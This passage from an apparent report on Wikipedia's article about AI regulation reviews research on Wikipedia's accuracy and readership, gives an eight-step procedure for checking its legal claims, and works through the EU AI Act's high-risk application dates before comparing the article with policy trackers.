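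Adam Brown's 2011 study of Wikipedia's coverage of US politics is closer to the subject. Brown checked thousands of articles on candidates, elections and officeholders, and found them almost always accurate but very often incomplete. Coverage was best for recent or prominent topics. The AI article is also incomplete, with some countries and state laws missing. It looks less accurate than the articles Brown checked, but Brown mostly checked settled facts such as election results, and the ten-entry test included entries that already looked doubtful.

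Wikipedia's coverage of the world is also uneven. Mark Graham and colleagues (2014) mapped articles about places and found that they were heavily concentrated in Europe and North America, with far fewer about most of Africa. The AI regulation article has entries for eight European countries, not counting Azerbaijan, and two African ones, plus three paragraphs on the African Union. South Africa's entry is two sentences about a draft policy that the government withdrew. Part of the difference may reflect where governments have been most active on AI, so readers can't tell from the number of entries alone how much of the difference is bias.

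## How journalists and students use the article, and how to check it

Little is known about who reads the article or what they do with it. No prominent news report, academic paper or course reading list seems to cite it. This is only weak evidence that people don't rely on it, because journalists and students often read Wikipedia for background and then cite something else. Wikipedia publishes daily view counts for every page, linked from the page history, but they don't show whether the readers are journalists, students or editors. Course notices on the talk page show that some students were assigned to edit the article, but not that students rely on it.

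Research on Wikipedia as a whole is more informative, though much of it is old.

### Students, journalists and judges

In 2010, Alison Head and Michael Eisenberg published a survey of 2,318 students at six US colleges. About half often used Wikipedia for coursework, mainly for background and alongside sources such as course readings and Google. The survey predates chatbots, which students probably now use for some of the same purposes.

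Marcus Messner and Jeff South studied 1,486 references to Wikipedia in five national US newspapers over eight years and found that the papers increasingly used it as a news source. Their method could not detect journalists who read a Wikipedia article without mentioning it.

In a 2009 hoax, Shane Fitzgerald, a student in Dublin, added an invented quotation to the Wikipedia article on the composer Maurice Jarre, who had just died. Several newspapers, including the Guardian, printed it in their obituaries, even though it had no footnote. Wikipedia's editors removed the quotation because it had no source, but journalists had already copied it.

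The best evidence on legal readers comes from "Trial by Internet", an experiment by Neil Thompson, Brian Flanagan and colleagues. Law students wrote more than 150 Wikipedia articles about Irish Supreme Court decisions. The researchers published a randomly chosen half and held back the rest, then compared how often later judgments cited the two groups of cases. A Wikipedia article raised a case's citations by more than 20%. The increase came mostly from the High Court, which has to follow the Supreme Court's decisions. The wording of judgments also showed signs of the articles' influence.

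Because the cases that got articles were chosen at random, the difference is unlikely to reflect the importance of the cases. The experiment doesn't show whether the judges, their assistants or the barristers read Wikipedia, or whether the articles led anyone to make a mistake. Still, if Wikipedia can influence trained lawyers writing about their own country's law, it can probably influence a reporter writing about foreign law.

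### AI assistants and old copies

Some people read Wikipedia only through an AI assistant. Profound, a company that helps brands appear in chatbots' answers, found that Wikipedia was the site ChatGPT cited most between August 2024 and June 2025, with 7.8% of all citations. The Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit together made up 15% of the sources in the Google AI summaries these people saw. When a page had a summary, they clicked on one of its sources in only about 1% of visits.

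These shares may have changed since 2025, and neither study was about AI law. But the click rate is worrying for anyone who gets legal information this way, because someone who reads a chatbot's version of a country entry may never see the date or footnote that would have shown it was outdated.

Wikipedia's licence lets anyone copy and adapt its text if they credit the source. The article has been copied to other sites and into files for offline reading, and adapted for children. Corrections on Wikipedia don't reach these versions unless somebody updates them. Anyone using the March 2026 offline file, for example, will still find Joe Biden's revoked order presented as current policy. Readers should first check that they have the live article on Wikipedia's own site.

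### A checking procedure

How much checking a claim needs depends on how the reader will use it. The steps below run roughly from quickest to slowest.

1. **Note the date the sentence refers to.** The New Zealand entry's claim that there is no AI-specific law is "as of July 2023", so it is more than three years old. If the sentence has no date, look at the publication date in the footnote, not the retrieval date. This step catches old news.

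2. **Open the footnote and see what kind of source it is.** It may be a government document, a news report, a law firm's summary or a blog by a company with something to sell. Find the passage that supports the claim. This catches misreadings, such as the Brazilian bill that the article describes as passed. For a simple past event, such as the year of a summit, a hurried reader can stop here.

3. **Look at the page history.** Its "Find addition/removal" link helps to find the edit that added a phrase. This catches vandalism and new text that few people have seen. It matters most for a striking claim without a footnote, and readers can skip it if a good source clearly supports the sentence.

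4. **Read the detailed article, if there is one.** This catches exceptions and later changes that the summary omits. It also usually supplies the law's exact name or number, which makes the next step much easier. A student who only wants background for a class discussion can stop here.

5. **Find the official text.** Search for the name or number on the site of the parliament, government or official gazette. This catches mistakes about what a law requires. Machine translation is good enough for finding the right passage in a foreign law, but someone who knows the language should check any wording that will be quoted.

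6. **Confirm that the law is in force.** Look for the clause on when it takes effect, then for later amendments or a repeal. For a bill, check its status on the parliament's site. This catches cases like Canada's lapsed bill. Nobody should publish a statement about current law, or act on one, before this step.

7. **Compare a tracker.** This catches laws the reader didn't know to look for. It is most useful when the claim is that a country has no AI law. The tracker should be one that the entry doesn't cite, since otherwise the comparison mostly tests whether an editor copied it correctly. If the official text has already answered the question, this step is optional.

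8. **Cite the official text.** If the claim is about the Wikipedia article itself, use the "Permanent link" in the page's Tools menu, which leads to the version read.

A permanent link shows an old version of the page, but any passage automatically excerpted from another article, as part of the Spanish entry seems to be, will appear in its current wording. A dated copy in a web archive avoids this.

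For a reporter who has only a few minutes and a question about current law, steps 5 and 6 are the most valuable.

### Example: when do the EU's rules for high-risk AI apply?

According to the article's EU entry, the AI Act's transparency rules started to apply on 2 August 2026, and the final milestone, on 2 August 2028, "includes regulation for high-risk AI in products". A hurried reader might conclude that all the high-risk rules start in August 2028. A company that sells recruitment software would comply eight months late if it made that mistake.

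Readers can avoid this mistake by following the footnote for the 2028 date. It leads to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which an editor opened on 10 August 2026. The timeline gives 2 December 2027 for the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. According to a note there, a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI amended some of the Act's provisions. The source was right, but the editor who summarised it left out the earlier date.

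A student could stop there, since the page is official and takes account of the amendment. A journalist should go on to the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. The amendment is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). It is dated 8 July 2026, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later. It rewrites Article 113 of the AI Act, which sets the dates, and Article 111, which deals with systems already on the market. The result is more complicated than either Wikipedia or the Commission's timeline suggests:

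| High-risk AI system | When the rules apply |
|---|---|
| Used in an area listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Covered by the product laws in Annex I, such as AI in medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| On the market before the relevant date | Generally only if its design later changes significantly |
| On the market before the relevant date and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

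Under the amendment's explanatory text, the exemption in the third row covers a whole type and model of system. If a company lawfully sells one unit before the deadline, it can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change. An article announcing that "all high-risk AI" must comply from December 2027 would therefore be wrong about both products and older systems.

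The amendment also removes machinery from the products to which the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead write similar requirements into the EU's machinery rules, and these should apply by 2 August 2028. A reporter writing about factory robots would need to check the machinery rules.

Even the August 2026 date for transparency has an exception. Companies whose systems for generating text, images, audio or video were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply with the rule on marking AI output.

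Readers who open the wrong version of the official text can find outdated dates. The AI Act as published in 2024 is still online with its original dates, which were 2 August 2026 for most of the Act, including the Annex III systems, and a year later for AI in products. EU legislators postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal website, also offers consolidated versions, which merge a law with its amendments. These are easier to read, but only the texts in the Official Journal are legally authentic.

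Summaries on official sites can also go out of date. In May 2026, a page at a different address with the same title as the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* listed the dates as August 2026 and August 2027. They were correct then, but anyone using a saved or old copy will now get the wrong dates.

For step 6, EUR-Lex marks the amending regulation as "In force", which doesn't mean that the high-risk rules apply yet. The AI Act has been in force since August 2024, but on 5 December 2026 the first high-risk deadline was still almost a year away.

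Two other pages are useful for a last check. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a short briefing by Tristan Marcelin of its research service, was last updated on 21 October 2026 and gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a free copy of the amendment that is easier to navigate than the Official Journal. The institute campaigns on AI risks, so the official version is better for citation.

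A journalist could safely write, "The EU's high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to AI in listed areas such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products." Legislators have already moved these dates once, so the journalist should check them again shortly before publishing.

### The article and the trackers

Four trackers are good for checking the article or as alternatives to it. The OECD keeps a database of national AI policies, partly with information from governments, and the article's paragraph on Greece cites it. The IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, follows laws and policies in selected countries. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments, records what parliaments are doing about AI, so it is useful for following bills. The University of Zurich publishes short descriptions of each country's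 approach in the AI Policy Observatory's *all country summaries*.

| Reference | Coverage | Who is responsible | Updates | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia article | 26 countries and four blocs | Volunteers, mostly under pseudonyms | Page history dates every edit, but entries have no review date | Free |
| OECD | Broad, including strategies and voluntary measures | OECD, with input from governments | Vary by policy | Free |
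| IAPP | Selected countries | IAPP | Periodic | Tracker free, some other material for members |
| Inter-Parliamentary Union | Parliamentary activity | Inter-Parliamentary Union | Periodic | Free |
| AI Policy Observatory | Selected countries and the EU | University of Zurich | Date on each country's page | Free |

The main advantage of the trackers is that a named institution is responsible for the content, but they can still be out of date. In a copy of the Zurich tracker from August 2026, the Australian page dated from March 2026, but the pages on Brazil and the EU had last changed on 30 June 2025. Wikipedia was the better source on the EU's dates, as the tracker still gave August 2027 as the start of the rules for AI in products. The tracker also put the maximum fine at 6% of a company's turnover, the figure in the 2021 proposal, instead of the 7% in the Act.

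On Australia, the AI Policy Observatory's tracker is more current than the Wikipedia article. The article says mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI "may be enforced through new legislation", but the tracker reports that in December 2025 the government instead chose a National AI Plan that relies mostly on existing laws and voluntary guidance. The tracker also mentions an AI bill that Colombian ministries sent to the Senate in May 2025, which Wikipedia's entry on Colombia omits.

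A recent date doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Wikipedia's entry for Brazil was still wrong about the 2023 bill after an editor added a ranking in September 2026. The Zurich page gave the bill's status correctly, although it was more than a year old.

Wikipedia's public page history gives it an advantage over most trackers. A tracker's editors may replace a page without leaving any public trace of the old text. Someone researching what was publicly said about a law in 2024, for example, may find the page history more useful than any current tracker.
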